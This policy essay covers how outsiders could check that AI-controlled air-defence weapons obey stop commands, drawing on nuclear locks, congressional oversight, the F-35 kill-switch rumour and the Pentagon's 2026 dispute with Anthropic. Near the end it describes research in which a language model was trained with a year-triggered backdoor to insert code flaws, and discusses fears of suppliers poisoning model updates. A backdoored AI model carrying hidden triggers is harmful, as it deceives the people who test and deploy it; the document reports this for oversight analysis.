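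Many information barriers used in nuclear inspections compare a warhead with a stored measurement of a genuine one, and that measurement is secret. The ministry has an advantage here because it can publish the hash of its tested software without revealing the code. But it can't run a modern air-defence AI on a computer as simple as an Apple IIe, so outsiders would not be able to inspect the battery's main computer fully.

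A better use of this research would be to keep the recording equipment simple. A small circuit on the launcher could count the stop orders that arrived and the missiles launched after them, and display both totals. Inspectors could check the circuit part by part, though they would still have to confirm that its wires led to the real radio and launcher.

### How ready the tools are

Hash functions are ready to use, but secure hardware for checking a rival's AI is not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check each other's AI projects and concludes that the vast majority need years of research and development. One goal it examines, which is close to attestation, is proving that a country has deployed the same AI model that evaluators tested. A secure area inside a chip could run only code that both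 countries had approved, without revealing secrets to either. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

The survey is about AI development in data centres, and some of its solutions would not work for weapons in the field. A data centre stays in one place, so inspectors can count its chips and install cameras. A missile battery moves, often hides, and may lose its radio link. An enemy could also capture one and spend months trying to extract its key. The survey describes chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to distant servers, but a battery's crew would want to keep its location secret.

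Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has handled. That preparation includes finding private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware during inspections. The ministry would need such methods for its batteries too, but it could not rely on the large concentrations of chips that make data centres easier to monitor.

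Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace advanced technology. The ministry might let an inspector choose a battery, copy its software in front of the crew and hash the copy on a computer that both sides had examined. The copy would stay at the base, and the inspector would leave with only the hash. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. A crew member could report that officers had told her never to use the stop command, an order that no hash or security chip could reveal.

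## Evidence given to legislators

A parliamentary committee could call that crew member as a witness. Unlike foreign visitors, legislators can also pass a law requiring the ministry to report to them, and can refuse to pay for the batteries. In 1960 members of the US Congress used powers like these to inspect nuclear weapons in Europe, and their visit helped persuade a president to put locks on the weapons.

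### The 1960 inspection and the nuclear lock

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at the bases of several NATO allies. American law required American forces to hold them until the president released them for use. But allied air forces kept some aircraft on alert with American bombs already attached, ready to take off within minutes.

Late that year Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent a group under Representative Chet Holifield to inspect the bases. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. He later recalled seeing fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs at the end of a runway, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. In early 1961 Holifield's group warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that American control over such weapons was weaker than official policy implied.

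After the trip, Agnew asked Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, whether a coded switch in the firing circuit could stop a stranger from arming a bomb. Cotter built a working model. By Agnew's account, they showed it to the Joint Committee, then to Kennedy's science adviser and finally to Kennedy himself. In June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those that American units held. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because Fred Iklé and others at the RAND Corporation had recommended combination locks in 1958.

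The inspection worked largely because the committee could get onto the bases. The Atomic Energy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about nuclear weapons. On the runway, members could see how weak American custody was in practice, whereas a briefing in Washington would probably have described it in legally correct terms.

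The legislators also brought Agnew, an expert who knew what a stranger would need to do to arm a bomb. He worked for a laboratory that designed the weapons, so he was not a neutral outsider, but he did not answer to the air forces whose arrangements he was judging.

Officials also had good reason to take the committee's complaints seriously. It handled the bills that authorised the Atomic Energy Commission's construction spending. A 1958 law gave Congress 60 days to reject agreements to share nuclear weapons information with allies before they took effect.

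Cotter's model showed that a lock could be built, but not that the armed forces would use it as intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that for years Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles in the United States to eight zeros, so that the need for a code would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied ever using that code.

A lock is also easier to rely on than a stop command, because the bomb stays safe if nobody enters the code, while a stop command works only if somebody notices a problem and acts in time. The closest equivalent for the missile batteries would be a permission to fire that expires, modelled on self-deactivating mines.

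Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. The armed services and appropriations committees now oversee military AI. They have ample control over funding, but no law obliges the Pentagon to keep them fully and currently informed about how its autonomous weapons behave.

### What Congress receives today

The Pentagon's main internal check on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition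 for the second.

At the design stage, the officials check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Before fielding, they must verify that trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions, and that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

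The evidence these officials see would answer many of an outsider's questions, but the Pentagon does not publish it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Over a year later, when Congress was about to require officials to report to its defence committees, DefenseScoop (2024) found them still "tight-lipped".

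That requirement is section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, one of the annual laws that set policy for the American armed forces. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary of defense must report every year from December 2025 to December 2029, listing:

- the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates
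- those that received a waiver of the review, with dates
- those under review
- those that officials reviewed and did not approve

Congress added to this the following year. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice and the annual reports must be unclassified but may each include a classified annex.

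Committee members can use the lists to find out which programmes to ask about. If a member sees that a weapon was approved in May, they know that three officials were satisfied, but not how often its crew tried to stop it or how often they failed. Neither law requires the Pentagon to hand over test results. A waiver notice is more informative than a list because it has to include reasons, but the weapon may have been in use for a month by the time the notice arrives.

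Some of the fastest weapons may never appear on the lists, because the directive exempts certain "operator-supervised" defences from senior review. These weapons fire by themselves but are designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption covers the defence of bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical attacks, which leave almost no time to respond, and saturation attacks, which involve more missiles or aircraft than a person could handle one by one. The weapons must target equipment rather than people.

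If the ministry's batteries were American, they would probably qualify for the exemption when defending a base, assuming the Pentagon counted a crewed aircraft as equipment. They would still need testing and clear deactivation procedures. They would need neither senior approval nor a waiver, so section 1066 would not require the Pentagon to list them. However, the directive requires acquisition officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and a committee could ask for those documents.

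The lists could also miss software that chooses targets for other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, the Pentagon could report fully on its drones without mentioning the software that directs them.

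### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI and reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

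A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops and foreign civilians. The letter (Gallego 2026) lists the ability to terminate a weapon's operation among the protections the directive is supposed to ensure. Gallego also raised a danger that ordinary testing could miss. An adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, to get those forces expelled.

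In his letter, the senator requested answers within two weeks. None of his six questions was directly about whether operators could stop the weapons. A letter is a weak tool because a single senator cannot compel a department to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the majority party's support.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons instead of relying on definitions. No public version of the update seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can still consult only the 2023 text.

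The reports to Congress would continue under a new directive, because both laws also cover any successor to the 2023 version. But the reports measure weapons against whatever the directive requires at the time. If the Pentagon dropped the rule about deactivation, a weapon without a stop command could appear on the list of approved systems, and the report would still be accurate.

### The Coons-Reed bill

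Congress could prevent that by writing the rule into law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, proposed this in June 2026 in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. A statute would also be harder to get around, because the Pentagon board that Kane and Chaudhry describe can waive testing requirements unless a statute sets them.

Under the bill, human operators must keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This is firmer than the 2020 principle, which does not specify whether a person or a machine gives the order. But the wording "disengage or deactivate" would let the Pentagon provide one kind of stop without the other. The bill also sets no time limit or reliability figure, so it requires a stop mechanism but leaves testers to decide how well it must work.

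The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each weapon before prototyping or formal development and, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, again before fielding. This involves fewer people than the directive requires. The under secretary also oversees the Pentagon's research priorities for autonomous weapons, and so has some interest in seeing them succeed.

Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant" of the weapon. If the contractor updated the battery's software every month, one verification could cover 36 versions. The update that made stop orders wait for the end of a firing sequence might easily pass as a similar variant.

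The bill's testing rules offer some protection against this. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, would have to ensure that weapons work against an enemy who adapts and that trained operators can clearly deactivate the weapons' functions. After the initial operational test, the Pentagon would have to test further changes, as the director instructs, for damage to critical safety features. The protection for Congress would therefore depend on how closely the director's staff could follow each update.

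The bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks from its policy, stop requirement and reviews. It would also exempt them from its testing rules, which cover only weapons under that policy. The directive excuses these weapons only from senior review, and only when they are used for local defence of bases and crewed vehicles or ships. The directive's own rules would still apply to the weapons the bill exempts, but only for as long as the Pentagon kept those rules.

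There is a case for treating these defences differently, because they have to fire very quickly and armed forces have used such systems for decades. By definition, they also give operators some way to intervene, but the exemption would remove the bill's checks on whether it works in the field. Speed makes those checks more important, because every second of delay in intervening may mean another missile is fired. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

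The bill has another exemption for weapons that no person monitors continuously. The secretary of defense would have to find that such a weapon was safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and then notify the defence committees. The exemption would take effect only if none of them objected within 30 days. This would give a single committee the kind of leverage the Joint Committee had. Courts might strike down this veto, though, because in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against laws that let part of Congress overrule the executive without passing new legislation.

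*Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed's (2026) summary of the bill, describes the manual override as necessary until AI systems are about as reliable as manned ones. The bill does not set that threshold. Its closest provision, the exemption for unmonitored weapons, leaves the comparison to the secretary, who would need far more trials than most programmes run to show that two very reliable weapons differ in reliability.

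The bill would also require the secretary to report to the defence committees every January until 2037 on "the administration of this section". It does not specify what the report must contain, so the secretary could comply without giving any test results.

### Kelly's bill and the incident repository

Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, had introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* a few days earlier. It is weaker than the Coons-Reed bill on the stop command but would produce much better evidence.

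| | Coons-Reed bill | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Operators must keep a means to disengage or deactivate | Operators can intervene or terminate force "to the maximum extent practicable" and when appropriate for the design |
| Check before fielding | Under secretary for research and engineering | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for weapons that can operate without human supervision |
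| Software updates | Tests of changes, as the director instructs | Tests after any significant update |
| Records for later review | System data, as the director instructs | Target selection, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Reports to Congress | Every year until 2037 | Twice a year until six years after enactment, plus classified briefings on incidents |

An independent "red team" would have to attack a weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and broken communications, before the director could certify it. The Pentagon would also have 18 months to publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, so that outsiders could at least judge whether the tests were demanding.

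Kelly's bill does not exempt fast defences, although its last section clarifies that it does not ban them. A supervised missile battery might not need certification, which applies only to weapons that can work without supervision, but it would still have to meet the design requirements.

The most valuable part of the bill is a central repository of incidents. Units would have to report malfunctions, unintended behaviour, near misses and cases in which a weapon selected a target its commander had not intended, even if it never fired. If a battery locked on to an airliner and an officer stopped it, the unit would have to report the incident. It would also have to report a case in which the battery lost track of the airliner without anyone trying to stop it, which a log of stop orders would leave out.

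The repository would still depend on crews noticing their mistakes and admitting them. To encourage this, the bill models the repository on aviation safety reporting. It would also give operators a way to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. Twice a year, the defence committees would receive a classified briefing on trends and corrective actions. They could not share the details with the public, but the Joint Committee also did much of its work in secret and was still effective.

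In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee combined the two bills in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows Coons and Reed but takes substantial parts from Kelly. The text would require methods for intervention or termination, records of how weapons select targets, and an incident repository. A House Armed Services Committee draft included proposals for an update of policy on autonomous systems and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

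House leaders released the final text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December 2026. The 4,110-page text also contains many unrelated bills. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate still seemed to be taking different approaches. Neither chamber had passed the text at that point, so no stop requirement or incident repository was yet law.

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does not include the Senate committee's general rules for autonomous weapons in its titles on procurement and on research and testing. Those titles do have sections on a repository for testing, an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. Negotiators did not necessarily drop the Senate's rules, which could be in a later title, since the House committee had put its own AI proposals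 under cyberspace.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Senate committee's rules would give the test office much new work, but the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. The office had already lost many of its staff after Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

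Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office is the closest thing most legislators have to a technical expert like Agnew. In one of its early assessments, it found that the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, did not adequately protect troops in simulated combat. The defense secretary cancelled the gun in 1985. By law, a major weapon programme still can't go into full production until the director has told Congress whether the operational testing was adequate.

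Hegseth argued in his memo that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The argument has some merit. The services have their own test agencies, which run most of the trials, and having a second set of officials review the same plans takes time. If the enemy fields new drones every few months, a long review can also lead to deaths.

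Reed objected at the time that such a small office might not be able to oversee important programmes adequately. This is a serious problem for stop commands, because the office's work on them would grow with every software update. The services' test agencies could do more of it, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons, so Congress would again depend on those organisations for its evidence, as it did before 1983. The cuts would do less harm if they removed only duplicate paperwork, but Hegseth's order cut the staff first and left the office to decide which work to drop.

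The Senate's plans might weaken independent testing in another way. Its bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. PolicyRisk, which publishes unofficial summaries of bills, reports that the head of this command would become the main operational test authority for such systems. That officer would understand the systems well, but would be testing what the command exists to promote.

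### What British legislators can see

The British Parliament has less access than the US Congress. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution* after an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. The report called for human control throughout a weapon's life, for Parliament to be at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons, and for the government to adopt a working definition of such weapons.

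In its February 2024 reply, the government accepted that people should remain responsible for the use of force but declined to adopt a definition. Its reasons were understandable, since a definition could quickly go out of date or limit Britain's options in international talks. But without one, Parliament cannot easily demand even the kind of list that Congress gets, because the Ministry of Defence would decide what belonged on it.

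In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a set of rules for dependable AI in defence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", compared with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". JSP 936 makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for that part's AI and requires them to consider safety and ethical risks. Members of Parliament can read these rules, but no law requires the ministry to tell them which weapons it has reviewed, how the tests went or when it made an exception. The ministry also does not publish its legal reviews of new weapons.

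Select committees can call witnesses and ask for documents, but in practice ministers decide what secret material to release, and civil servants give evidence on their behalf. A committee that asked how often a battery had failed to stop would probably get a general assurance or a private briefing. It might learn more from retired officers, who can speak more freely but may not know about the latest software.

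Parliament also has less control over money. The House of Commons approves the defence budget in a few large totals and does not vote on individual weapons, so a committee can't withhold funds for a battery until the ministry provides its test results. The National Audit Office can inspect the ministry's documents and report to Parliament. Its auditors could find out whether the ministry had tested a stop command, though they would need engineers' help to judge whether the tests were adequate.

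Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, regularly sees classified material about the intelligence agencies. A similar committee for autonomous weapons could examine test reports and visit batteries without publishing anything useful to an enemy. It would need its own technical staff and the right to choose which batteries to visit.

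## Evidence given to allies, and who else can switch a system off

Unlike legislators, an allied government can't subpoena the ministry or cut its budget. But the ally's aircraft may fly within range of the ministry's batteries, so it wants to know whether the batteries will stop when they endanger its pilots. If it buys some of the batteries, it also wants to know whether the ministry or the contractor could switch them off from abroad. These concerns conflict, because a pilot at risk would like as many people as possible to have a stop command, while an owner wants to be the only one with it.

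### What NATO provides

In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI, and it kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under the governability principle, users must be able to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system behaves in unintended ways. Switching off is only an example, as it is in the later Political Declaration. The principles also provide for testing throughout a system's life, but through "NATO and/or national" certification. An ally could therefore certify its own batteries under its own rules, and the principles would not entitle other members to see the results.

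NATO also has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert. NATO (2023) announced that the board had begun writing a certification standard in February of that year and would finish by December. Under NATO's terms of reference for the board, this would be a process standard, which covers how a team works. An assessor might confirm that the battery's developers had written a test plan without checking how often the battery stopped within ten seconds. Under the same terms, the managers of NATO's own AI projects assess themselves, and national governments may choose whether to use the board's tools.

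NATO's work gives allies a shared vocabulary and a place to ask questions, which makes their test reports easier to compare, but a pilot can't use it to find out whether a particular battery will stop.

### What an ally can see for itself

Allies get better evidence by working with the battery's owner. Under a test-sharing agreement, the ministry could give an allied engineer its full results, including every failure and the jamming strength that broke the radio link, a figure it would never give a hostile neighbour.

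Allied forces also agree on common procedures, such as the routes their aircraft fly and the codes they use to identify themselves. They can agree in advance whom a pilot should call if a battery locks on to her, and practise the call. In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan (2025) proposes that states assess any AI that influences the use of force, and suggests the assessment could map who has explicit authority to intervene or abort. When forces fight together, that map should cover the officers of every country involved.

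A liaison officer posted to another force's headquarters can learn whether commanders would actually use the stop command. She can watch the crews on ordinary days for months, and good behaviour is much harder to stage for that long than for a morning.

In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like an anti-radar missile. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms, and some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. A test of the Patriot's stop command would have revealed almost none of this, but a British officer posted to the battery might have noticed the missing equipment and the gap in training.

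### The alleged kill switch in the F-35

In March 2025, just after the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine, several governments began to worry that the United States could disable fighter jets it had sold them. *Do US F-35 jets have a 'kill switch'?* (Watling, 2025) described reports that Ukraine might soon be unable to use its American-supplied F-16s properly, and fears elsewhere in Europe that the same could happen there.

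The fears centred on the F-35, a stealth fighter Lockheed Martin builds for a programme of twenty countries. A rumour that it contained a remote "kill switch" seems to have started on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. Portugal and Canada were already reconsidering their plans to buy the jet. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned whether Washington might restrict how buyers used or maintained it, or withhold components.

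On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied, "There is no kill switch." It added that agreements with the buyers ensured they could sustain and operate their aircraft. Several governments that had ordered the F-35 also rejected the rumour, and Belgium's chief of defence said the jet was not remote-controlled.

The denial is weak evidence, because an office hiding a switch would have issued the same denial. The risks of installing a switch are a better reason to believe it. If a buyer found one, Lockheed Martin would struggle to sell another jet abroad. American squadrons also fly the F-35, so an enemy who discovered a switch in the shared design might be able to use it against them.

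But TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that, even without a switch, any fleet would soon start to become unusable if it lost American-controlled maintenance, supplies and computer networks. The jets also need up-to-date files to help them recognise enemy radars, and most buyers depend on facilities in the United States to produce those files. The programme office had answered a question about a kill switch, but Melo was asking whether Portugal could count on using the aircraft without continued American support, which no inspection of the jet could settle.

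These doubts did not deter every buyer. Fortune (2025) reported that by August, Canadian defence officials were making a strong case for buying all 88 F-35s in Canada's original plan, and that other allies had increased their orders. They may not have believed the denial, but accepted the dependence because no European company had a stealth fighter to sell them.

### Why the absence of a switch is hard to prove

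One demonstration is enough to show that a battery has a working stop command but, as with the converted bombers, no number of demonstrations can prove that it has no hidden switch. If the buyer runs the battery 2,995 times without an unexpected shutdown, that is good evidence that it rarely shuts down by accident. It is almost no evidence against a deliberate shutdown, because whoever controls a hidden switch would not use it during the trials.

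The buyer could try to trigger the switch, but the supplier might have protected it with a secret code. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If testers tried a million a second for a year, they would cover about one in 10²⁵ of them.

Reading the source code, the instructions that programmers write, is a better approach. Britain pressed for access to the F-35's software during the 2000s, but in 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner country would receive the source code. Even full access would not rule out a hidden switch. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, could insert a secret way in that appeared nowhere in the source code. A supplier could also hide a switch in a chip or add one in a later update.

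Showing that a shutdown signal cannot reach a battery is easier than showing that the battery contains no hidden switch. If the battery has no connection to the supplier's network and its radio accepts only the buyer's messages, the supplier has far fewer ways to reach such a switch. The buyer would still have to consider triggers that need no outside message, such as a date or a location.

### The Pentagon as the worried buyer

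In 2026 the Pentagon had a similar worry about one of its own suppliers. Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude AI models, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, partly because it believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

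In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In a supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records several undisputed facts about who could switch Claude off:

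- Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down.
- Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users asked the model to do.
- A deployed model did not change by itself, and an update meant replacing it with a new one.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it for use.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new model. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it had no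 articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

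Lin had given less weight to similar incidents. In the refusals she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The two laws also differ in that the law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before Katsas covers "any person" who may manipulate it. Katsas held that the second law requires no bad motive, and that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade association that supported Anthropic, objects that this reading treats openly stated contract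 terms as if they were sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

The government's strongest point was about future versions. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Testing one model provides little evidence about what its supplier will put in the next, and may not even uncover everything in the current one. In 2024 researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

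This problem extends beyond Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its case there depended on whether it could trust the company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly, in support of the government, that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. By that standard, Portugal had good reason to worry about the F-35 whether or not the jet contained a switch.

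On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Whatever the outcome, other suppliers should note that undisputed evidence about the deployed model did not end the dispute, because the buyer then doubted the next update.

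### Evidence that would answer both questions

Joint trials, with allied officers at the console, are the best evidence that a battery will stop when it endangers an ally's forces. A buyer could also measure its dependence on the supplier by cutting its batteries off from the supplier's networks, updates and spare parts for three months, then counting how many could still fire and how many still stopped on command. This trial would not rule out a hidden switch, but the buyer would learn how long it could fight if the supplier withdrew support.

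Access to the source code helps most if the buyer's engineers compile it themselves, with tools they trust, and load the result. Attestation could then help confirm that each battery was still running that version. The buyer would have to repeat this work for every update. Refusing updates would keep out new off switches, but would also leave existing faults unfixed and the battery less able to recognise new threats.

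The buyer should also control the cryptographic keys. Engineers can design a battery to reject any update or remote stop order that is not signed with the right secret key. If each update needed both the supplier's signature and the buyer's, the supplier could not install one alone. If the buyer created and kept the key for stop orders, the supplier could not send a valid one that way, though the hardware could still contain a second, hidden route.

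Separate keys could also let a visiting air force protect its pilots without being able to shut down the owner's air defences. The owner could lend the visitors a key that stops a battery from engaging one aircraft for a minute but cannot deactivate the battery. The owner would have to guard against theft of the key, because an enemy could use it to protect a bomber.

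## What disclosure gives away to an attacker

A stop command makes a missile battery hold its fire, which is what an attacking air force wants. Evidence that would reassure an outsider could therefore help an enemy. If a test report shows that crews need seven seconds to decide whether a target is an airliner, an enemy planner learns how long their confusion lasts. If it also gives the strength of jamming that blocks a stop order, the planner knows how much jamming to use.

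An enemy who triggered the stop command could do serious damage. A battery that fires every four seconds would launch 15 fewer missiles if the enemy halted it for one minute during a raid. Officers who feared this might disable the stop command, much as Strategic Air Command reportedly set its missile launch codes to eight zeros.

Governments have similar worries about any restraint on military AI. In February 2026, fewer than half the countries at a summit in Spain signed a non-binding commitment to human oversight and robust testing, and the United States and China declined, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", because each government fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit its restraint.

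### Why nuclear missiles can't be destroyed after launch

The American armed forces have already had this argument about nuclear missiles. A safety officer can destroy a missile that strays during a test flight, but nobody can recall or destroy one launched in earnest. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) describes this as a deliberate choice, made because officials feared electronic sabotage. It quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Strategic Air Command refused to fit a self-destruct device in case the Soviets found a way to detonate every missile in flight.

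The physicist Frankel (1990) made a detailed case, in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, for fitting nuclear missiles with a means of destroying them remotely after launch. His starting point was a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon". Nearly twenty years later, the United States still had no means of doing this remotely. Frankel searched archives and questioned former senior officials but found no official study of the idea.

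In Frankel's scheme, sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a coded order by satellite, and the missile would destroy itself in space. The centre would also tell the target country where to look. Quietly disarming the warhead would have been cheaper, but the target country would still have seen a missile coming and might have retaliated. An adversary therefore had to be able to see that the missile had been stopped, but Frankel worried that a state could fake even an explosion.

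Each missile would obey only an order containing the right 32-digit binary number, chosen at random from about 4.3 billion possibilities. If a missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. With 1,000 missiles, each with its own code, the enemy's chance of destroying even one would be about one in 43,000.

A spy was a bigger danger than a guesser, and Frankel proposed several safeguards:

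- Crews would change the codes regularly and encrypt each new one with a key they used only once.
- Separate sites would hold the codes for different groups of missiles, so a spy at one site could not disarm the whole force.
- Some codes would be split, so a thief would need pieces from more than one place.
- After an irrevocable decision to launch, commanders could send a second code that switched the destruct device off permanently.

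Frankel added the last safeguard, a second code, after McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". But this code would also be worth stealing, because a rogue officer could use it to make an unauthorised launch unstoppable. Frankel suggested that only senior commanders hold it.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were extremely uncomfortable with a device that could abort an attack after launch, mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. Frankel also considered whether a president who could abort an attack might be more willing to start one, but thought the history of the Cold War made this unlikely. That view is in tension with his argument that the device would make a threat to launch on warning of an attack more believable, since leaders would have about 20 more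 minutes to check the warning. The ministry has a milder version of the problem, because officers who trust the stop command may leave a battery in automatic mode for longer.

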